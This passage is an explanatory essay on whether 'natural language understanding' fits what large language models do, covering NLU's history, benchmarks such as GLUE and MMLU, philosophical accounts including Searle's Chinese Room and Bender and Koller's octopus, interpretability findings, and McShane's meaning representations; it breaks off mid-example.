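# Does "natural language understanding" describe what large language models do?

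## What the label "natural language understanding" refers to

Natural language understanding (NLU) is a branch of artificial intelligence whose aim is to get computers to work out what people mean when they write or speak. A "natural" language is one like English or Arabic, as opposed to a programming language. Since about 2018 many writers have also used the phrase for something that large language models (LLMs) do. An LLM is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and most are then trained further to follow instructions. The linguist Marjorie McShane and other critics object that the phrase overstates what these systems can do, because understanding takes reasoning about meaning, context and speakers' goals. McShane wants to reserve the term for systems that do such reasoning. Others answer that success on a wide range of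 tests is good evidence of understanding.

People use "natural language understanding" to mean a research goal, a family of test tasks, a component of dialogue software, or the judgment that a system understands. The two sides of the debate often have different meanings in mind.

### A goal of research

The oldest of these uses is as a name for the goal. In December 1974, *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (Wilks, 1974) surveyed and compared programs written to pursue it. The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd had written at MIT a few years before. Winograd thought the best way to study complex models of language was to write a program that understood language within some domain, according to Cardiff University's *Winograd's SHRDLU*. His domain was a robot with a hand, an eye and some toy blocks. People typed questions and commands in English. When a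 pronoun or phrase was ambiguous, the program checked how the blocks were arranged and picked the reading that fitted. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that worked on stories. They stored the usual course of an event, such as a restaurant meal, and used it to answer questions about things a story had left out.

Researchers at the time knew that "understanding" was a loaded word. In the 1975 survey *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, Klinger kept it in quotation marks and warned that computer scientists meant something much narrower by it than the public did, roughly "the addition of logical relationships or semantics to syntactic processing". STUDENT, which turned algebra word problems into equations and solved them, met this narrower definition, but ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, did not, because its replies had little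 to do with the information in the user's sentence. Klinger also described how programs that do qualify can fail. If a user mentions liking Chevrolets and having a large garage at home, then adds that two will fit, a program that links garages to houses but not to cars cannot interpret the last remark. Klinger doubted that success in such narrow domains showed much about ordinary language, and critics now make a similar argument about benchmarks.

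By 1980 NLU had its own chapter in Stanford's *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, and the first issue of *AI Magazine* had printed the chapter's overview, Avron Barr's *Natural Language Understanding*. Hendrix (1980), of SRI International, wrote that fluent machine understanding "remains elusive" despite considerable progress over more than two decades of work.

Textbooks still define the field by that aim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes NLU as developing methods for "capturing meaning and intent". It contrasts NLU with natural language generation, the production of readable text, and classes language modelling, the task of predicting the next element in a sequence, under generation. By this division, an LLM starts out as a generator. A chapter near the end discusses whether it also understands.

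### A family of test tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) sort text benchmarks into two main types, natural language understanding (NLU) and generation. Roughly, systems read something and pick an answer in NLU benchmarks, and write text in generation benchmarks.

The GLUE benchmark, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, made this usage standard. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets that the field already accepted as hard and interesting. A year later, systems had passed the estimate of human performance on it, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder set of eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE.

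| Task | Suite | What the system has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GLUE | Is this sentence grammatical English? |
| SST-2 | GLUE | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? |
| MRPC | GLUE | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? |
| QQP | GLUE | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? |
| STS-B | GLUE | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? |
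| MNLI | GLUE | Does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it, or neither? |
| QNLI | GLUE | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? |
| RTE | Both | Does one text follow from the other, yes or no? |
| WNLI / WSC | Both, in different formats | Which person or thing does a pronoun refer to? |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | What is the answer, yes or no, to a question about a passage? |
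| CB | SuperGLUE | Is the writer committed to the truth of a clause inside the text? |
| COPA | SuperGLUE | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | Which of several answers to a question about a paragraph are true? |
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | Which name from a news article fills the gap in a statement about it? |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | Does a word have the same sense in two snippets? |

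A system's score on either suite is the plain average of its task scores, though the tasks vary a good deal in difficulty. A reader can often tell a good review from a bad one by spotting a few adjectives. In one WSC item, Mark told Pete many lies, which Pete then put in a book, and the question is whether "He" in "He should have been more truthful" refers to Pete. To answer it, a reader has to think about who did what.

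Wang and colleagues wanted the SuperGLUE tasks to test the ability to "understand and reason" about English texts. Most college-educated speakers had to be able to do the tasks without special knowledge, and a computer had to be able to grade them. The grading condition ruled out some writing tasks, because the automatic measures for them were poor. Whether a task counts as an NLU task therefore depends partly on how easy it is to grade.

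Several of the tasks are versions of natural language inference (NLI). The system gets a premise and a hypothesis and must label the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, or "neutral" if neither holds. Wang and colleagues wrote a diagnostic set of such pairs for GLUE, which doesn't count toward the main score. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird".

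If the longer sentence is the premise, the label is neutral. The speaker has never seen a hummingbird at rest but may have seen dozens in the air, or none at all, so the shorter sentence might be true or false. If the shorter sentence is the premise, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. The two sentences share almost all their words, so counting the overlap doesn't help determine the label, which depends on how "never" combines with "not". Most listeners would also gather from the longer sentence that the speaker *has* seen hummingbirds flying, since there would be little point in saying it otherwise. The label doesn't reflect this inference because NLI, as GLUE marks it here, covers only what strictly follows, which is only part of what people take from a remark.

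The same rule applies to a SuperGLUE item whose premise reports the death of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and whose hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have a famous accident, but nothing in the premise supports the hypothesis, so the right answer is that it does not follow.

### A component of dialogue software

Among people who build voice assistants and customer-service bots, NLU often refers to a module. Suppose a user says, "Get me a table for four at an Italian place on Friday, not too late." The module first picks an intent from a list the developers wrote, here something like "book a restaurant". Then it extracts the details that intent requires: party size four, cuisine Italian, day Friday. Other parts of the software search for a table and compose the reply. If the developers made no slot for a vague time, the module ignores "not too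 late".

This sense is less ambitious than the research goal, and the definition in van Duijn and colleagues covers it quite well, since they describe NLU techniques as mapping unstructured language onto a structure that a computer can act on. People who say "the NLU" in this sense are not praising the module, and they would still call it that if it misrouted half its calls.

### A verdict

In the verdict sense, crediting a system with natural language understanding means claiming that it understands language. People mostly notice this claim when someone denies it. In *Caveat Lector*, an article on LLMs in legal practice, Mik (2024) states flatly that they "do not understand text". Mik argues that nobody can learn meaning from any amount of text alone, because using language also requires an understanding of the world. Better scores would not answer this argument, because it is about how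 the models learn.

The GLUE paper uses both the task sense and the verdict sense within a paragraph. Wang and colleagues begin with the human ability to understand language, which they call general, flexible and robust, and complain that most "NLU models" work only on the task they were built for. An NLU model here is one that does NLU tasks, though it plainly lacks the ability the tasks are named after.

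### How language models came by the label

In June 2015 Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research lab, said at the opening of its Paris office that "the next big step for Deep Learning is natural language understanding". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. LeCun used "natural language understanding" to name a goal, and he said he wanted machines to understand whole sentences and paragraphs. The computational linguist Christopher Manning quoted the remark in an essay that Nautilus reprinted as *Last Words* (2017).

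Three years later Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first GPT model, the ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They begin by stating that NLU "comprises a wide range of diverse tasks", and their examples include question answering and textual entailment (another name for NLI). The goal has become a list of tasks, and "improving" in the title means getting better results on them.

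The researchers first pre-trained the network on over 7,000 unpublished books to predict each next word piece. This training adjusts the network to maximize the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁) over the whole text, where uᵢ is the piece at position i, k is how many earlier pieces the network can use, and P is the probability it gives to the piece that actually came next. After "she poured the coffee into a", a well-trained network gives "cup" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. For NLI, they joined each premise and hypothesis with a separator, added one output layer, and trained on pairs that people had already labelled.

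Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, did much the same at Google a few months later, and their title also ends in "for Language Understanding". They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of these, and trained their network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. Then they fine-tuned it for each GLUE task separately. BERT's GLUE score is therefore an average over several copies, each trained for a different task. A fine-tuned copy returned only a label or a number, so it could not hold a conversation.

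Tests for the next generation of models were different but still described as measuring language understanding. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the benchmark known as MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They tested GPT-3 by prompting, which means steering a model with input text without changing its parameters. Each prompt contained up to five solved questions followed by a new one, and they took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability.

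Hendrycks and colleagues thought GLUE and SuperGLUE measured linguistic skills more than overall language understanding, because systems scored near human level on them while still falling well short of people in general. Their benchmark, MMLU, therefore also tests knowledge. One medical question describes a patient with low blood calcium after a thyroid operation and asks which vessel was damaged. A reader could understand every sentence of the question without knowing the answer. "Language understanding" on MMLU therefore includes a good part of a university education, which is much more than it meant for the pair of sentences about hummingbirds.

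Many recent systems are reasoning models, which are LLMs with additional training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Given the thyroid question, such a model would first write out which vessels supply which glands. This changes how the model arrives at an answer, but a benchmark with "understanding" in its name still scores only the answer.

### One sentence, four readings

Product announcements make claims like "Model X leads in natural language understanding," which can mean four different things. As a statement about the research goal, it means that Model X has come closer than its rivals to grasping what people mean, which could be true even if all of them are far off. A benchmark researcher would take it to mean that Model X has the top score on a suite such as SuperGLUE or MMLU, and would want to know which one. To a company choosing a phone assistant, it means that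 Model X correctly identifies the user's intent and the details of the request more often than competing products do. As a verdict, it means that Model X understands language better than other models do, which implies that it understands language at all.

All four can be true together. The benchmark claim and the phone-assistant claim are independent, because a model that tops SuperGLUE may still misclassify requests using one firm's list of forty intents. Both can also be true even if the verdict is false. Mik could accept every benchmark score and still deny that the model understands a word.

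The goal reading is harder to assess, since it depends on whether higher scores are progress towards the goal. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that presenting the varied tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general evaluation implies that success on them is at least progress towards language understanding. Wang and colleagues, who made the benchmarks, were more careful when the scores came in. By July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for people, but they did not conclude that it understood English better than people do. They wrote that there was still substantial room for improvement towards GLUE's broader goals, and that the benchmark could no longer measure it. Concluding from a score that a system understands language requires the further premise that it could not do these tasks so well without understanding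 the sentences in them.

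## What it takes to understand a sentence

Whether a system could do the benchmark tasks without understanding the sentences in them depends on what understanding is, and language researchers disagree about that. A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed, according to Mitchell and Krakauer's *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). The question concerned what is possible in principle, so respondents could not have answered it by looking up a benchmark score.

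### Ability, representation, consciousness

Suppose a cook hands someone a bowl and says, "The soup's still too hot." What must be true of the listener for us to say they understood?

On the ability account, a listener understands a sentence if they can do the right things with it. A listener who understands "The soup is still hot" can wait or blow on the soup, say no when a child asks whether it's ready, and tell from "still" that it was hot earlier. A wide range of right responses, including in unfamiliar situations, is proof of understanding, whatever goes on inside the listener. The idea has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use, and it suits the way AI researchers use benchmarks.

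On the representation account, the listener needs an internal state that stands for the situation. One part of the state stands for the soup and another for its temperature, and the two parts are related as the soup and its temperature are, so that news about one changes what the listener does about the other. The state also has to connect to actual soup in a suitable way, through the senses or through other people's reports. An internal pattern that matched the soup by accident would not qualify. McShane's systems write out such a state as a text meaning representation. To prove understanding on this account, a researcher has to find the state inside the system, show that the system uses it, and trace how it came to be about soup.

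On the consciousness account, understanding a sentence requires consciously grasping its meaning. The listener experiences the words as meaningful and knows what "too hot" is like from having burnt their tongue. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate a version of this view with the word "tickle". A language model can use the word well, but it has never felt a tickle, and on this view understanding the word means mapping it to a sensation rather than to other words. Proving that a system understands in this sense would require showing that it has experiences, and there is no accepted way to do that.

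Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), sort the options slightly differently, into two core accounts, "ability based" and "model based". A theorist can add further requirements to either one, such as a causal history that links the system to its subject, or subjective experience. In their terms, the representation account described here is a model-based account plus a requirement about history, and the consciousness account adds a requirement about experience. They don't choose between these accounts, but they point out that people's sense of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have, which is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with that feeling. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further and argues that understanding language does not require consciousness.

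Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of real measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance, so it gets only 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the score must say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On the representation account, EQUATION understands them better, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list of measurements. A careful defender of the ability account can agree, because EQUATION can answer questions that LOOK-UP can't. If the table has entries for one second and two seconds but none in between, LOOK-UP has no answer for one and a half seconds, while EQUATION gives about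 11 metres.

As the example shows, a test score can be part of what understanding is, or it can be evidence of something else, either a broader ability or an internal state. These two roles are easy to confuse. Only the ability account allows a score to be part of understanding.

Each account allows degrees of understanding. A listener's ability can cover more or fewer situations. A representation can be deeper, as Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because Kepler's follow from Newton's, and it can have more links to its subject, or more direct ones. Someone who has tasted strawberries brings more experience to the word "strawberry" than someone who has only read about them. But on the consciousness account, a system with no experience understands nothing, however well it performs.

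### The Chinese Room

Towards the end of the 1970s, some people working on AI were saying that machines could already understand human language to some extent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. The philosopher John Searle argued against this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His main example was Schank's story programs. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though this is never stated in the story.

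Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room where he receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with rules for which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but unlike the Chinese stories, he understands them.

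The argument goes like this:

1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Searle, in the room, follows every rule that the computer would follow.
3. Searle does not understand any Chinese.
4. So following the rules is not enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer that does nothing else doesn't understand it either.

Searle notes that his Chinese room argument does not depend on the details of Schank's programs, so it applies equally to an LLM. Better performance does not answer the argument, because the room's answers are already perfect. Searle claimed that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding. He thought that human beings are a kind of machine, and that an artificial machine could also understand if it had the same causal powers as the brain.

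The most common response is the systems reply, which accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stores of symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that the system wouldn't either, since it is just a part of him.

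That last step is weak, because a part of a person can do things the person can't. An immune system, for example, can distinguish measles from flu even if the person can't. Searle does better by comparing the two sets of abilities the man now has. The part of him that handles English "knows that 'hamburgers' refers to hamburgers", while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. Searle adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say the stomach understands too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

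What the room proves depends on which account of understanding is correct. On the ability account, something in the room understands Chinese, because the right answers keep coming out. Searle would say this is what's wrong with the account. On the representation account, the verdict depends on the rule book, which Searle describes only in outline. If the book pairs every possible question with a ready-made answer, nothing in the room stands for a customer or a hamburger. If the rules instead make him keep notes in which one symbol tracks the customer and another tracks what happened to the food, and the answers depend on those notes, then the room has the structure the account requires. The open question is then whether the notes connect to hamburgers. On the consciousness account, Searle is right unless the room contains a mind other than his own, which few people find easy to believe.

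Much of the argument's appeal comes from imagining yourself as the computer and noticing what is missing. That is hard to do with an LLM. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and producing one word piece takes at least about one multiplication per parameter. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 5,500 years to produce a single word piece, so imagining a clerk with a rule book is a poor guide to what such a calculation might contain.

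### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted this line of thought to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Unlike Searle, who focused on what a program is, they focus on what a model learns from. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or sounds. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with words, which is about something outside language. Meaning is then a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. In the soup example, e is the string of words and i is a warning not to eat yet.

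The argument then needs only two more premises. The first is that a language model's training data contain only form, so the model gets many examples of e and none of i. The second is that nothing can learn a relation from examples of only one side. It follows that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. As long as they only make small talk, A may never notice.

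Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build one. But it has seen B respond to messages with similar words, so it sends back something like "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that the reply had no meaning and A read one into it.

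Later an angry bear attacks A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. A stock reply won't help, because the answer depends on what a person can do with sticks against a bear, and the octopus knows nothing about either. Bender and Koller write that A would then find out that B had gone, if A survived long enough. They gave a similar message to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the previous year, and its reply would not have helped.

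Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which undermines the bear episode as a prediction about what models trained on text can do. This does not refute the argument, because its premises are about what is in the data. A defender can say that a chatbot still has only form, but far more of it than the octopus had, since the web contains thousands of accounts of people meeting bears and the octopus heard only two people talking. But if the octopus could have saved A's life by eavesdropping on enough people, then lacking meaning in Bender and Koller's sense no longer predicts failure, and the ability account does not need the distinction between form and meaning.

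### Replies to the octopus

Christopher Manning's *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022) proposes that understanding a word's meaning consists in grasping a network of connections between the word and other things, which can be objects or other words. On this view, a denser network means better understanding. Manning rejects the definition that linguists and philosophers usually use, which takes the meaning of an expression to be the objects or situations it describes.

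His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and a richer one if they have also heard it played. Someone who has never come across a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, can connect the word to India, to reeds and to music. They can make more connections if they learn that it has holes like a recorder's, several reeds and a flared end.

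Suppose a reader has met the word "shehnai" only in two sentences from a novel. In one, shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house, playing their pipes. In the other, a man dislikes the shehnai's wail but is determined to do everything the groom's family might expect. The reader can gather that a shehnai is a pipe, that it wails, and that it has something to do with weddings. Manning says this reader understands the word less well than the person who has held a shehnai, but also knows things about it that the other person doesn't. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, but the degrees don't always fall on a single scale, so there may not always be an answer to which of two people understands "shehnai" better.

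An LLM is in the position of the novel reader, but has read far more. Manning concludes that on this definition there is "no doubt that pretrained language models learn meanings", though he says these meanings are often very incomplete. His disagreement with Bender and Koller is thus partly about definition, since he counts links between words as meaning and they do not. A printed thesaurus also contains a dense network of connections but understands nothing, so his definition has to require using the network as well as having it. This brings his view close to the representation account.

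Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue against the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, though no such machine can exist. People can think about an aphid-sized accordion without ever having seen one. Even "postage stamp", which looks like a word for a kind of paper object, doesn't get its meaning from the object's physical features. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps that exist only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps. On their view, called conceptual role theory, something is a stamp because of its place among other concepts, roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that links stamps with letters, payment and delivery in the right way has, on this view,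 already acquired part of the meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can pick up those roles from text because human concepts produced the text. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them, and a learner might similarly work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. Piantadosi and Hill cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding network, which was never given a zinc ion in training but often arranges a protein's side chains correctly around the place where one belongs.

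Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that people can understand a word without having met everything it could refer to, but not that a learner can do without any contact with the world. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" because they know about aphids and accordions. Piantadosi and Hill accept part of this. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, and they agree that the octopus lacks some aspects of "coconut", such as what one looks like. Their case is weaker on communicative intent, which is what Bender and Koller's definition is about. Piantadosi and Hill consider it "probable" that LLMs do some implicit planning of what an utterance will achieve, but this was a guess in 2022.

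Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, makes a related argument, drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who compared vocabulary to mathematics. Mathematicians prove most statements from other statements but accept a few axioms without proof, and speakers likewise can define most words through other words but must take a few as self-evident. Borchmann infers that a model needs only to master the relations of "justice" to "fairness", "law", "crime" and other words to use it correctly. That may be right for "justice", but the comparison favours Bender and Koller on "hot" and "coconut", because people learn such words without definitions, and an octopus with access only to text has no evidence of what they mean.

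The octopus may also no longer resemble the models. Many of the strongest LLMs now process images, audio or video as well as text, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Developers also train the models further on human ratings of their answers. Some systems can use tools, for example to run a program they have written and read the error message. Chen and colleagues count all of these as possible causal links between a model and the world. Some philosophers hold that text is already such a link. People today can refer to Napoleon only because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him, and an LLM's training data belong to the same chain.

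Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone, so it does not cover a model that learns from pictures of coconuts. Experiments would have to show how much such a model learns about meaning. Searle's argument still applies. He had already considered putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motors, and he replied that the camera would just send more symbols into the room. The man would match those by shape too, without knowing they came from a camera. Anyone who thinks image training settles the question must therefore reject Searle's argument on other grounds.

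### Looking inside the models

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that if meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to one another, then neither the training data nor the training objective can show that a system lacks it. Someone has to examine the states. Interpretability researchers do this by trying to work out what the numbers inside a neural network encode and whether the network uses them.

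The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since one move can flip many discs, you can't tell from a list of moves who holds which square without working through all the flips. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It never saw a board or the rules, which puts it in much the same position as the octopus. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with one particular opening, a quarter of the game tree, that the researchers had kept out of the training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the work.

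To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they used probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Here, the probes predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but they were fairly complex, and simpler ones did badly. That left room for doubt, because a powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it off the model, as van Duijn and colleagues warn.

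Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of the doubt in the same year by looking for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. Linear probes now worked almost perfectly. For each state, a linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a direction that the probe has learned and b is a constant, and it picks the state with the highest result. It can do little more than read off information already in the activations.

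Both teams then edited the activations. When they changed a disc from black to white in the model's internal record of the board, or erased one, the model produced moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one. So the model uses this record to choose its moves.

Later work has mostly supported this. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) addressed the worry that the earlier results might come from the probing method. Across seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it recovered the positions of the squares with up to 99% accuracy without giving the models any labelled boards. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing one layer of Othello-GPT has some effect but editing several works better, which suggests that the model builds up the board gradually. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based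 Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the 25-million-parameter network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

In 2026, *MetaOthello* extended the setup to models that learn several sets of rules under which the same moves lead to different boards. It also defines "world model" in the narrow sense that interpretability researchers now use, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Researchers have found similar records of the board in chess-playing models.

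On the ability account, the legal moves in unfamiliar games already showed understanding, so these findings add only a reason to expect the ability to hold up in games that nobody has tested. On the representation account, they are strong evidence that a model can learn from form alone to represent what the form describes, at least in this one small world, and they count against the premise that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the position of every disc, while the words "The soup's still too hot" leave open which soup, how hot, and why the cook mentioned it. Othello moves also don't convey intents in Bender and Koller's sense.

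Good performance doesn't guarantee a good internal model either. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. The system did well judged by the ability account and badly judged by the representation account.

In a second experiment, in 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked inside a commercial LLM, Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found millions of features. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a phrase like "the colored bridge in SF", a description in another language or a photograph. It was most active only when the input described or showed the bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

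The researchers also raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model had previously replied that it was an AI and had none, but now it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz regard the feature as a functional counterpart of a concept, because a single internal state unifies many descriptions of one thing and drives what the model writes. The feature's response to photographs matters too, because it connects the feature to the bridge through more than words. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's real features.

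Colour words offer a more direct test of what text leaves out. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the internal representations of models trained only on text reproduce key features of the geometry of colour space. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then gave language models a few examples that tied words to actual colours or directions, and the models could match the rest of their colour or direction words to what they name. Piantadosi and Hill cite both results as signs that the right relations were already in place. If so, a text-only model needs only a few examples to connect its words to the world. Bender and Koller can still reply that those connections are the meaning, and that the model had learned only form from text.

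None of this bears on the consciousness account, because a system that feels nothing could contain a record of an Othello board or a feature for a bridge.

For the other two accounts, the evidence about language itself is the thinnest. Van Duijn and colleagues compare evidence about how models behave, what their activations encode, and whether they use what is encoded. For linguistic understanding, they rate the first as extensive, the second as growing and the third as sparse, limited to circuits for narrow linguistic tasks. One reason the third is sparse is that intervening on a model requires access to its internal parameters, which restricts most researchers to small models and narrow tasks. The representation account is therefore supported by good evidence about Othello boards, some about bridges and colours, and very little yet about what happens inside a model when it processes "The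 soup's still too hot".

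## McShane's argument for reserving the label

Marjorie McShane builds programs that write out a record of what a sentence describes, whereas interpretability researchers search trained networks for one. She and the cognitive scientist Sergei Nirenburg direct the Language-Endowed Intelligent Agents Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Their programs rely on a dictionary and a model of the world that people entered largely by hand. In *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, McShane (2017) proposed reserving the name NLU for "actual deep understanding". She thought mainstream natural language processing (NLP), the wider field of computing with text, had almost nothing in common with the pursuit of understanding. The article came out in December 2017, some months before the first GPT model, so she was criticizing the statistical programs of the time.

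What she means by deep understanding is clearest from what her system does with a short sentence.

### "A brown squirrel is eating a nut"

The system's lexicon lists the senses of English words. Its ontology lists concepts, such as INGEST or SQUIRREL, and what is typically true of each. The capitals distinguish concepts from English words. In 2017 the lexicon held 30,000 senses and the ontology 9,000 concepts.

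First, a parser that other researchers developed identifies "squirrel" as the subject of "eating" and "nut" as the object. The system then looks up "eat" and finds three senses. Two belong to the idiom "eat away at", one for what rust does to a pipe and one for what someone's behaviour does to your nerves. The system drops both because the sentence lacks "away at". In the syntax part of the remaining sense's entry, "eat" takes a subject and may take an object. In the meaning part, "eat" stands for INGEST. The subject's meaning fills the role of AGENT, the eater, and the object's meaning fills the role of THEME, the thing eaten.

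Next, the ontology restricts who can eat what. The agent of INGEST is normally an ANIMAL, though the system can relax this to include organisations, to handle sentences like "The fire department eats a lot of pizza." The theme is normally a food, drink or medicine. It can also be an animal or plant if the constraint is relaxed, but never a HUMAN. "Squirrel" and "brown" have one sense each, and both fit. "Nut" has three: a food, a crazy person and a machine part. Neither a person nor a machine part is a permitted theme, so only the food remains.

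The system now copies the meaning part of the entry for "eat", numbers the event, and puts the chosen concepts into the roles. The result is a text meaning representation, a structured and unambiguous record of what the sentence means:

| Item | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| INGEST-1 | AGENT | SQUIRREL-1 |
| INGEST-1 | THEME | NUT-FOODSTUFF-1 |
| INGEST-1 | TIME | The time of speaking, which a separate procedure has yet to work out |
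| SQUIRREL-1 | COLOR | BROWN |

Once this record is in memory, any later step that uses the nut treats it as a food. The record has one part for the animal and another for what it eats, and links them as eater and eaten. This is roughly what the representation account of understanding requires.

However, this works only as well as the knowledge people entered. McShane admits that lions can eat humans and says the ontology is meant to capture how the world typically works. The concept names also mean nothing to the machine. As she notes, they resemble English only for the convenience of the people who maintain the system, and random strings of characters would work just as well. Searle's clerk also matches symbols whose meaning he doesn't know, so the Chinese Room argument counts against McShane's system as much as against an LLM. To credit her system with understanding, one has to accept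 that the right kind of structured record can be enough, and an LLM's defender can then use the same standard.

### Buckets and grandmothers

Matching words against stored constraints often leaves more than one reading. The lexicon allows "He kicked the bucket" to mean either that he died or that his foot hit a container. McShane's system uses "the" as a clue. "The" often refers to something already mentioned, but not in idioms or in phrases like "the sun", so the system looks for an earlier mention of a bucket.

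In one of her examples, someone advises keeping paint in a tall bucket and on a tarp, so that accidentally kicking the bucket won't stain the floor. The system scores "your paint", "a tall bucket" and "a tarp" as things "the bucket" might refer to. "A tall bucket" scores very high because it is nearby and maps to the same concept as "the bucket". A bucket also fits well as the object of a literal "kick", while the idiomatic reading loses points for not using the bucket already mentioned, so the system chooses the literal reading.

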